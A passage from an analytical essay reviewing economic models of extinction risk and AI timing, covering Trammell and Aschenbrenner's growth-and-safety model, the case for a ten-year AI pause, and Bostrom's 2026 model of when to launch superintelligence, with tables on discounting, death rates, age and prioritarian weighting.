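That model gives no reason to expect technology to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth provides one. As in Jones's first model, richer people value life more highly relative to consumption, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Danger may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, applied it to extinction risk.

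In the 2020 version of that paper, Aschenbrenner has society divide its inventors between consumer technology and safety technology. If a larger economy is much more dangerous and new discoveries quickly become harder to make, catastrophe may be unavoidable. The 2024 version is simpler. Technology grows at a fixed rate, and a planner chooses only x, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy instead of giving up for safety:

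consumption = A × x

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving the share of output consumed cuts it to a quarter. Risk aversion over consumption (γ) is 1.5, and the planner's discount rate and the growth rate of technology are both 2% a year. The planner spends nothing on safety for about 25 more years, during which the hazard rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.18%. After that, the planner spends a growing share of output on safety. In the long run, technology still grows by 2% a year, but consumption grows by only 0.8%.

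Under the formula, the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes over 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

Whether humanity can survive for good depends on γ, as the next table shows for the simulation's other settings.

| Risk aversion over consumption (γ) | Yearly danger in the long run | Chance of surviving for good |
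|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Falls by about 0.4% a year | About 65% |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1 ÷ time | Zero |
| 0.8 | Settles at about 0.2% | Zero |

When γ is above 1, people near the ceiling on how good life can get lose little by giving up consumption. When γ is below 1, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner never reduces the danger to zero. At γ = 1, the danger approaches zero, but so slowly that the total danger over time still grows without limit.

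A small change in γ can therefore reverse the advice to someone who wants humanity to last as long as possible. At γ = 1.5, growth gives humanity a good chance of lasting indefinitely, while stopping gives it none. At γ = 0.8, growth leads to a yearly danger of about 0.2%, or an expected 500 years before catastrophe, while stopping at today's 0.1% gives an expected 1,000 years. The second case is plausible, since Lashkari's estimates of γ are all below 1.

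The planner's discount rate also matters, because an impatient planner puts less value on the future and spends less to protect it. This rate can differ from that of the person judging the result. Someone with no pure time preference can favour growth because they expect quite impatient governments to spend more on safety as their citizens get richer. But making the planner more patient may do far more good than growth. In the long run, cutting the planner's rate from 2% to 1% reduces the yearly danger by about 43%. To get the same reduction from wealth alone, technology would have to be 16 times as advanced, which takes about 140 years of 2% growth.

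### When progress can be too fast

The 2024 version adds transition risk, a yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Jones assumes this in his models of AI risk. If ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total risk. This could happen if several risky experiments are harder to handle at once than one at a time.

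The 2025 version covers the case where both kinds of risk are present. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The earlier example with the fix 100 years away shows why. The table below adds transition risk to that example and sets ζ at 2, so doubling the speed roughly doubles the transition risk.

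| Transition risk at normal speed | Total risk at half speed | Total at normal speed | Total at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 2.5% | 19% | 12% | 9.5% |
| 9.5% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| 33% | 33% | 39% | 57% |

With no transition risk, faster is always safer. The best speed is twice normal when the transition risk is 2.5%, normal when it is 9.5%, and half of normal when it is 33%. Stopping is never best, because the fix would then never arrive.

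Safety policy may allow a higher speed. Once the planner in the 2024 version has begun to spend on safety, a brief burst of faster progress lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

When β is 2, raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the limit on ζ from 3 to 2. The limit falls because cuts to consumption become painful sooner when γ is higher, so the planner responds less to the extra danger.

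Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates the case for speed. It assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as when a city tests its wastewater for new diseases. But some measures, such as protective equipment, are ones every laboratory has to buy for itself.

### A ten-year pause in AI

A pause can be weighed in the same way as Bostrom's delays. If dangers other than AI carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, they lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point over ten years. If successful AI would end those dangers at once, a ten-year pause improves humanity's chances only if it cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point or more.

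That could be easy or impossible, depending on the starting probability. If it is 30%, safety needs to improve by only about a quarter of one per cent a year, but if it is 2%, the rate has to be nearly 7%. At 1%, the pause has to remove almost the whole risk.

One percentage point probably overstates the risk of waiting ten years, because 0.1% a year is a high figure for the danger from existing technology. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft removed the dangers that depend on new technology from Ord's estimates, which left 0.3 to 4% a century. Ten years at those rates would add between 0.03 and 0.4 points of risk. If only AI were paused, other research would also continue, and better vaccines might lower the danger in the meantime. And if AI would leave nuclear arsenals in place, delaying it wouldn't prolong the danger they pose.

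The next table compares people who agree about AI but want different things. The last row uses the present death rate, as in the comparison with Barnett, and leaves out the danger from existing technology.

| What the person wants | Cut in catastrophe probability needed for a ten-year pause |
|---|---|
| The most good over the whole future, with no other dangers | 0.000001 points |
| The best chance of survival, at 1% danger a century | 0.1 points |
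| The best chance of survival, at 0.1% danger a year | 1 point |
| The fewest deaths among people now alive | 7.5 points |

For someone who doesn't discount, counting existing dangers makes the loss from a pause about a million times larger. That person should still accept a ten-year pause that cuts the probability of catastrophe by three percentage points, but someone who counts only the deaths of living people should refuse it.

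### Rivalry, and dangers that money cannot remove

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, objected that the early version of the model leaves out almost the whole problem by assuming that one planner decides for the world. Such a planner would build no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared properly for Covid-19 after earlier outbreaks. Real countries build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, and they may keep doing so however rich they become.

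Another participant in that discussion replied that impatience does more harm than rivalry. If the United States cared equally about everyone in the world, it might pay ten times as much to prevent extinction. If it stopped discounting the future, it might pay many times more than that, even if it cared only about its own citizens. Shulman answered that patience can make rivalry worse, because countries that care more about the future have more reason to compete for control of it. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists called for a preventive war because they feared totalitarianism in the long run.

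Shulman's side of this exchange is more convincing on AI, since countries and companies are already racing to build it. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. If governments still spend too little despite this, more wealth may not fix the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. The objection doesn't undermine their other argument, because even a society that makes poor choices benefits if protective technology arrives sooner.

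The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth could make the world safe even with good policy. Harris's *Summary* (2023) explains his argument that the early model ties danger to consumption, whereas the worst dangers seem to come from technology itself. For example, the threat of bioterrorism grows with our ability to make and spread biological materials. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* replies that research papers do no direct damage until someone uses the ideas in them, so production may be the right thing to measure.

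The 2024 version deals with this by making the danger rise directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism. But it also assumes that β is greater than α, which means society can always lower the danger by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Thorstad questions that too. If a future technology let any student make a deadly plague at home, a government might be unable to keep people safe however much it spent. Some protective technology could itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth might also be able to steer one towards it.

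### From technology in general to AI

Thorstad's paper leaves out the possibility that AI could end the danger. A commenter, Larks, objected that most people expect a safer future mainly because of this possibility. But AI would have to remove nearly all the danger to make a vast difference. In the same discussion, titotal calculated that permanently halving an extinction risk of 20% a century would lengthen humanity's expected future only from four centuries to nine.

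*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies the general result directly to AI. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. That is true if each step is dangerous for as long as it lasts. If the danger comes from switching on each new system, speed doesn't change the total risk, and if researchers need the time between steps to make the next system safe, speed increases it. AI may well involve both ongoing risk and risk from each new system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) classes the operation of existing models as a state risk and the development of stronger ones as a transition risk.

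The general result also assumes that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the danger by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity may then survive for good if dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows with time to the power 1.5. AI could resemble the second case if faster progress in its abilities leaves safety research behind. It could also speed up safety research and medicine, which would bring it closer to the balanced progress in the general result.

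Greater wealth may also reduce risk too slowly to help with AI. In the simulation, society waits about 25 years before it spends anything on safety, and the danger then takes centuries to fade. One reader of the 2019 draft asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually think in decades. Another conceded that if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth might never come.

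A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for speed may fail if AI makes peak danger very high. Today's danger is low by comparison, so it could be better to spend a larger share of resources on safety before proceeding. Clancy adds in *When technology goes bad* that AI may not be subject to the pressures that have limited harm from earlier technologies. Most people don't want to create a disaster, and democracies tend to give more powerful tools to those trying to prevent one. An AI with its own goals might not share that reluctance.

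Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion allows for treating AI differently from other technologies. They support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress, and they observe that encouraging vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than changing the speed of all research. Someone who wants only to minimise the risk of extinction could therefore favour faster progress in most fields and still support a pause in AI.

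## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which he circulated in February 2026, Bostrom asks when the people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting view, which he doesn't endorse all things considered but thinks may be one part of a more plausible view. In his model, the main danger of standing still is that people grow old and fall ill, while for Trammell and Aschenbrenner it is that humanity might not survive.

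Bostrom compares building AI to surgery for severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison some critics of AI make with Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. The operation may kill the patient, but without it, the disease will, and success would bring many years of better health. The patient can also wait until surgeons get better at the operation, at the risk of dying first. How long to wait depends on how ill the patient is, how fast surgeons are improving and how much the patient values distant years.

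### Now or never

The simplest version of the model leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives them about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, it would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

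The 97% figure drew a lot of criticism. Bostrom replied to one commenter that it concerns only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading.

The result also depends on assuming no pure time preference. Most of the 1,400 years are centuries away, so discounting removes nearly all their value. With a constant yearly chance of death m and a discount rate ρ, a remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years today, which gives the following cutoffs.

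| ρ per year | Life without AI, in discounted years | Life after success, in discounted years | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 0.5% | 33 | 175 | 81% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% |

If launching superintelligence carries a 50% risk of death, someone who doesn't discount future years should launch, because they can expect 700 more years of life if they launch and 40 if they never do. Someone who discounts at 3% a year should never launch, because the same comparison becomes 16 discounted years against 18. The advice changes at a discount rate of about 2.4%, well above the economists' mean of 1.1%.

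The 1,400-year figure hardly matters to anyone who discounts at 3%. Even living forever would be worth only 33.3 discounted years to them, which would raise their cutoff from 44% to 45%. Two commenters called the figure arbitrary, and one suggested that a million or a billion years would have done as well.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Never launching is right only if the AI would never get safer. Bostrom then lets the catastrophe probability p fall by a fixed fraction each year. To keep the algebra simple, he converts that fraction into a continuous rate r, so a 10% yearly fall gives r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. As before, q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after.

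The result is easiest to see by imagining that the AI is ready today. A successful launch would be worth C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ) to each person alive. Putting it off brings two gains and one loss, at these yearly rates:

gain from living in the meantime: q₀

gain from a safer launch: r × p × C

loss from deaths and discounting during the wait: (m₀ + ρ) × (1 − p) × C

Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains together exceed the loss. They balance when p equals

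launch threshold = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r)

If life after a success is longer but no better than today's, q₀ and q₁ are equal and the formula shrinks to

launch threshold = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r)

People should launch at once if the risk is below this threshold. Otherwise they should wait until it falls to the threshold, which takes ln(p ÷ threshold) ÷ r years.

The launch threshold is much lower than the now-or-never cutoff. With no discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 19% and the cutoff is 97%. Launching at a 50% risk is far better than never having the AI, but worse than waiting a few years when that would cut the risk to a fraction of that level. The next table shows how the best wait changes with the rate of safety progress, again without discounting.

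| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch threshold | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

As Bostrom points out, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If progress is slow, waiting buys too little safety to be worth the deaths, and if it is fast, the job is soon done. The longest waits come in between. (One commenter who rebuilt the model found a misprint among the slow cases: with a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14.)

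Another commenter worried that the best delay under the model might be three years now, three years again a year later, and so on forever. After a year, the best delay would be two more years, because the risk falls while the threshold stays the same.

Some of the longer waits would still outlast most people now alive. With 3% discounting, a 50% risk and safety progress of only 0.1% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's model is 142 years away. At the death rate he assumes, only about 3% of people now alive would live to see it.

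### When impatience delays a launch and when it hastens one

Discounting lowered the now-or-never cutoff, and it also lowers the launch threshold if life after success is no better than life today. Suppose the risk is 17% now and falls by 10% a year. Without discounting, the threshold is 19%, so people should launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, the threshold is 15%, so they should wait about 1.1 years.

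Now suppose life after success would be ten times as good and the risk is 25%. The person who doesn't discount has a threshold of 19%, so they should wait about two and a half years, while the person who discounts at 3% has a threshold of 32% and should launch now.

| Life after success | Risk today | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as today's | 17% | Launch now | Wait 1.1 years |
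| Ten times as good | 25% | Wait 2.5 years | Launch now |

Discounting can favor launching later or sooner because it has two effects. It reduces the present value of the centuries of extra life, which weakens the case for risking a launch. It also makes people less willing to delay benefits. This second effect doesn't matter if superintelligence only lengthens life, because the extra years come at the end and next year is equally pleasant either way. But if life after launch is also ten times as good, people spend each year of waiting at a tenth of the quality they could have had. That bothers an impatient person much more than a patient one, who expects over a thousand good years whether they start in 2027 or 2030.

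How much better life has to be for the second effect to win depends on safety progress. From the formula, discounting favours an earlier launch when

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁) ÷ r

Discounting favours an earlier launch only if life after success is sufficiently better than today's. It has to be more than 23% better if the risk falls by 10% a year, and at least 3.4 times as good if the risk falls by 1% a year. With no safety progress, discounting always favours caution. In Bostrom's tables for a life twice as good, with an 80% risk, raising the discount rate ρ from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 22 years to 31 if safety improves by 1% a year, but shortens it from 12 years to 10 if safety improves by 10% a year.

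If AI brought only wealth, whether it could make life 23% better would depend on risk aversion over consumption. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, even unlimited consumption raises the worth of a year only from 6 to 7, a 17% improvement, which isn't enough. With log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption makes a year 67% better, which is enough. Two equally impatient people could therefore disagree about whether impatience favours an earlier or later launch, because they disagree about how much money can improve a life. But Bostrom hopes for much more than wealth. He imagines medicine restoring old people to full youthful vigour, and for someone in constant pain, a life several times as good is easy to imagine.

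No matter how good life after launch would be, some risks are too high to accept. As q₁ grows without limit, the threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34% at 3% discounting and 10% safety progress. Life before launch then counts for almost nothing by comparison, but when the risk is above 34%, waiting is still better because it improves the chance of a successful launch faster than deaths and discounting reduce the value of success.

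The second reversal matters more than the first. In the first, a person who doesn't discount expects about 1,162 more years from launching now and 1,157 from waiting 1.1 years. The difference is even smaller for the person who discounts, so either would lose very little by following the other's advice. In the second, waiting two and a half years would lose the impatient person about 5% of the value of the future and gain the patient person about 1%.

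### Risk aversion over years of life

Bostrom then adds risk aversion over life-years by applying a parameter, γ, to the total discounted, quality-weighted years a person can expect. His central value for γ, 0.26, comes from surveys in which health economists asked people to choose between longer and shorter lives.

These are some of Bostrom's results for 3% discounting, safety progress of 10% a year and a life twice as good after success.

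| Risk today | γ = 0 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 1.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 9.0 years |
| 80% | Wait 11.1 years | Wait 12.5 years | Wait 13.0 years |

So γ adds a year or two. It can still change the answer in a close case. In the now-or-never choice with a 3% discount rate and life no better after success, γ = 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 44% to 35%, so a 40% risk becomes too high. These figures may exaggerate the effect of γ. People who say a fortieth extra year is worth less than the first may dislike risk, or they may just care less about a year so far away. If the survey answers reflect both, adding a 3% discount rate counts part of the impatience twice.

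Some of the extra waiting comes from the enormous value the formula puts on the first weeks of remaining life, rather than from safety. At a 50% risk and safety progress of just 0.1% a year, someone with γ = 0.26 should wait 1.9 years, although the risk falls only from 50% to 49.9% in that time. Someone who dies in a launch today gets no further life, and the formula counts even a short delay as a large improvement on that. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve that penalises having no further life less heavily, and with that curve the same person should launch at once.

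When γ is 1 or higher, an immediate catastrophe is infinitely bad in the model. It makes x zero, and the value assigned to x, which is log x at γ = 1 and x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) at higher γ, falls without limit as x approaches zero. Launching today is therefore never worthwhile if it carries any risk of immediate catastrophe, even a one-in-a-billion risk with a million years of life to gain.

A later launch remains possible, because everyone will have lived a little longer by then. With γ = 1, a 1% risk and the assumptions of the last table, the best wait is about three and a half months, during which the risk falls from 1% to 0.97%. Nobody would plan a launch on this basis, which is a reason to distrust the formula at high values of γ.

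Jones avoids this problem because his γ applies to consumption, and a catastrophe in his models kills people instead of reducing their consumption towards zero. A γ of 2 is ordinary when applied to money, but in Bostrom's model it would rule out every immediate launch.

Much of the difficulty comes from leaving out the years people have already lived. If a 30-year-old with 40 years left applies γ to their whole lifespan, an immediate catastrophe counts as a 30-year life rather than zero years. Without discounting, their now-or-never cutoff is then about 78% at γ = 1 and 42% at γ = 2. These cutoffs are still much more cautious than 97%, but they no longer rule out every gamble.

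### Too many deaths

A constant death rate of one in 40 means 2.5% of people die every year, roughly the risk for someone in their seventies in a rich country. The real figure is 0.75%, which the comparison with Barnett uses and Bostrom's own count of daily deaths implies.

The model overstates the death rate because it uses a constant rate to produce an average of 40 years of remaining life, whereas real people's risk of death starts low and rises with age. This doesn't affect the undiscounted now-or-never choice, which depends only on the average length of life, but it matters a great deal for timing. The case for launching this year instead of next depends on how many people will die in between.

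Putting 0.75% into the formula, with no discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, gives

(0.0075 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.0075 + 0.105) ≈ 6%

instead of 19%. To see what this does to the waits, let the death rate start at 0.75% and climb by 3.7% a year as today's population ages, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. The table again assumes that life after success is no better than now.

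| Risk today | Bostrom's death rate, no discounting | Bostrom's death rate, ρ = 3% | Realistic death rate, no discounting | Realistic death rate, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 4 months |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 3.5 years | Wait 5 years |
| 17% | Launch now | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 7 years | Wait 9 years |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 8 years | Wait 10 years |
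| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 16.5 years |

At risks of 10 to 20%, a range that many people who worry about AI would consider plausible, the advice changes from launching now or within about two and a half years to waiting between three and ten years. In this range, the change in the death rate affects the advice far more than either 3% discounting or γ = 0.26. It also requires no change of values, since every case in the table still counts only people now alive.

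Discounting still reverses some decisions, but at lower risks than in Bostrom's version. If success makes life longer but no better, a 3% discount rate changes whether to launch now only when the risk is between about 5% and 6%. If life after success is ten times as good, launching immediately is best up to a 7% risk without discounting and a 24% risk with it. At a 20% risk, someone who doesn't discount should therefore wait about eight years, while someone who does should launch today, a much wider disagreement than in Bostrom's version. Discounting also starts to favour speed at a smaller improvement in life after success, about 6%.

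Slow safety progress would restore much of the case for an early launch. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the undiscounted threshold would be 39% at the real death rate, compared with 69% at Bostrom's rate. A more dangerous world would also strengthen the case, and Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence could make wars or engineered pandemics more likely. But such disasters would have to kill about 140 million more people every year to bring total deaths up to 2.5% of the population a year.

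Better medicine would favor a later launch. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them would expect to be alive then. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. The complaint is fair, because the paper's conclusion depends on both.

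The same commenter came closest to making the point about death rates, writing that the analysis suits a person over 60 with cancer and no family better than it suits people alive today. Nobody else in the long discussion under Bostrom's post raised it. The surgery comparison has the same weakness. Bostrom's heart patient expects to live for several more months and has to decide soon, while the average person will also die eventually without treatment but has more time to decide. In the model's terms, someone with six months left has a yearly death rate of 2. At 10% safety progress, their launch threshold is 95%, compared with 6% for the average person at today's death rate.

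The commenter's worry about endless delay is also stronger when the model uses realistic ages. If decision-makers repeated the calculation every year for whoever was then alive, births would keep the death rate near 0.75% instead of letting it climb. Starting from a 17% risk, the wait would grow from about seven years to ten. It would still end, because the risk keeps falling, but the extra three years would harm the people who were old at the start.

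### What the patient wants

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent to an operation on the whole world, although a surgeon would ask for a patient's consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree, and doubts that they would. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

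He offers no survey to support this, and the answers would probably depend on the question's wording. But the model can represent a person who attaches no value to living beyond a normal lifespan by setting m₁ equal to m₀. If life after success is also no better, the threshold is zero. If it is twice as good, the threshold is about 10% without discounting, at Bostrom's death rate and 10% safety progress. So people who don't value very long lives could still accept some risk for better lives, though about half as much.

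Bostrom answered a similar objection about consent in the discussion of his post. He said that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the odds, and that one can work out what a choice would mean for people without settling who ought to make it. That seems right, but it means the model can't show that a government or company is entitled to launch once the risk drops below the threshold.

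Another gap is that people care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit argued in the same discussion that people want happy lives for their children and don't want the world to end. Bostrom considers family ties and expects them roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier launch for hers. That covers only ties between people now alive. Haggstrom says he also cares about future generations, who can't die before the launch and so don't have that reason to want it earlier.

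Habryka went further and argued that the choice of whom to count already determines the answer. If only living people matter, and only AI can save them from death, then of course they should accept a large gamble. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care much more about present citizens than about all the people who might exist in the future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

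Even a little concern for the future lengthens the wait. One commenter reran the basic model, with Bostrom's death rate and no discounting, for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. At a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and expect about 1,120 more years of life. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and expect about 1,008.

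For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the death rate of individuals doesn't matter. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder's 2021 forerunner of Bostrom's model, weighs the risk of launching against the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety progress cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the launch threshold is about 1%. A risk of 17% today would take about 27 years to fall that far. The wait is seven years for someone who counts only living people at realistic death rates, and there is no wait in Bostrom's undiscounted model.

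## Whose deaths count, and would faster AI prevent them?

Bostrom's model assumes that everyone would live 40 more years without AI. In reality, people's remaining years vary widely, so two people who both care only about those now alive can still disagree about when to launch. A ten-year delay hardly affects a healthy student's chance of living to see the launch, but her grandmother would probably die before it happened. The model also relies on the forecast that a successful launch would soon stop most people from dying.

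### An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports that a 20-year-old American can expect to live another 59.7 years and an 80-year-old another 9.4. Its survival figures imply that about 0.08% of people in their early twenties die each year, compared with 5.8% of those in their early eighties.

Suppose an 80-year-old woman and a 20-year-old woman both face a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI is launched today, and that this risk falls by a tenth each year. Neither discounts the future, and a successful launch would give each of them Bostrom's 1,400 years of life at today's quality. His timing formula gives the 80-year-old a launch threshold of about 36%, which is above the current risk, so she should want a launch today. The 20-year-old's threshold is 0.1%, because her death rate is already almost as low as the one Bostrom expects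 after a successful launch. Her threshold rises as she ages, so she should want to wait about 23 years, until the risk has fallen to meet it at 1.7%.

Launching today gives the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old 1,120 expected years each. Waiting 23 years raises the 20-year-old's figure to about 1,350 and cuts the 80-year-old's to less than 30, since she would almost certainly die before the launch. They share the same values and agree about the risk, the rate of safety progress and the benefits of success, so they disagree only because the 80-year-old has fewer years left to live. If the choice were to launch now or never, they would hardly disagree, because the highest risks they would accept are 96% and 99%.

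Bostrom expects people who are poor, sick or miserable to prefer an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The next table tests this for people whose lives would become ten times as good after success, which is one way to represent a bad present life.

| Assumptions | Launch threshold at 20 | Launch threshold at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better | 0.1% | 36% |
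| No discounting, life ten times as good | 0.7% | 36% |
| 3% discounting, life no better | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 20% | 44% |

Without discounting, poverty hardly affects whether a young person should favor launching now. She would get the same centuries of better life whether they began now or in 23 years, so she should still wait for the risk to fall. At a 3% discount rate, the highest risk she should accept to launch now is just above 20%, so at a 20% risk she should favor launching, like the 80-year-old. A 20-year-old whose life is already about as good as it would be after a launch should still wait. Bostrom is therefore right about the young poor only if they are also fairly impatient.

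The world's median age is a little over 30. At American death rates, a 30-year-old who doesn't discount should wait about 19 years when the risk is 20%. For the whole population, the best wait is only about eight years, because that calculation adds up everyone's expected years and old people lose so many of theirs by waiting. If everyone voted for their own best date, the launch would probably come later than the date that gives people now alive the most years in total.

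### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom distinguishes this from the idea that poor people get more out of extra money. Suppose a rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so a hundred-dollar bill would help them as much as it would help a poor person. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch of superintelligence, partly because the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch.

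How much earlier depends on how strong the priority is. Giving some people extra weight changes the average death rate in the timing formula. As an illustration, suppose the tenth of the population closest to death accounts for half of all deaths. At the present world death rate, with 10% safety progress and no discounting, the launch threshold is 6% if everyone counts equally, 8% if that tenth counts double, and 13% if it counts five times as much. At a 10% risk, someone who counts that tenth double should still wait, while someone who counts it five times as much should launch now.

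It is less clear who is worse off. If the worse off are the people with the fewest years left, prioritising them favours the old and supports speed. If they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, prioritising them favours the young and supports waiting. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems odd that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely because he has lived less.

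He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which would give the two patients equal claims. In rich countries, he expects people aged about 80 to be the worst off by this measure, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress. At present American death rates, however, today's 80-year-olds would live to 89.4 on average and today's 20-year-olds to 79.7, because the 80-year-olds have already survived the accidents and illnesses that kill many people earlier. Ordinary medicine would have to add almost ten years to the younger group's lives before the older group became worse off. It might do so over 60 years, but if it doesn't, giving priority to people with shorter total lifespans favours the young and a later launch.

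The argument from poverty is more secure. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. People in poor countries are younger on average, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but, according to Bostrom, does not close it. The poor therefore have somewhat less time to wait for any cures, and they may also be the last to receive them.

### Whether seventy years is enough

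Some people think that dying at 30 is a misfortune but that living far beyond 70 adds little to a life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives first claim on health care to people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, but on the full cup view, living far beyond 70 would still add little.

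Taken strictly, the full cup view removes most of the 20-year-old's reason to gamble. At present death rates, she can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years between 20 and 70, and at the rate Bostrom assumes after success, about 49. If life got no better, her now-or-never cutoff would fall from 96% to about 4%. The 80-year-old would have nothing left to gain or lose. Prioritarians would also have to give extra weight to people who have not yet reached 70, and most of them do better by waiting. The view matters less if AI would greatly improve life before 70. If AI made each year twice as good, the 20-year-old's cutoff would be about 52%.

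Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, declining abilities and loneliness. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored youthful health and friends and family could expect to live on as well. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

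That is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even in poor health. But it fits poorly with Bostrom's examples, which use lives two or ten times as good as present ones. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a healthy year at most about 9% more than their present one, so for these patients most of the improvement would have to come from something other than health. The patients were also considering only a single year, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would value a second century.

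### One extinction or billions of separate deaths

Bostrom's model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of people expected to die. Jones's model also treats the two cases as equivalent.

A critic on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted his paper, based an objection on this equivalence. The critic argued that almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble with extinction is worse, because the 3% who survived the killings could still have descendants. So if the plan is unacceptable, the gamble is too. The critic added that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts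 at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk is still 32%.

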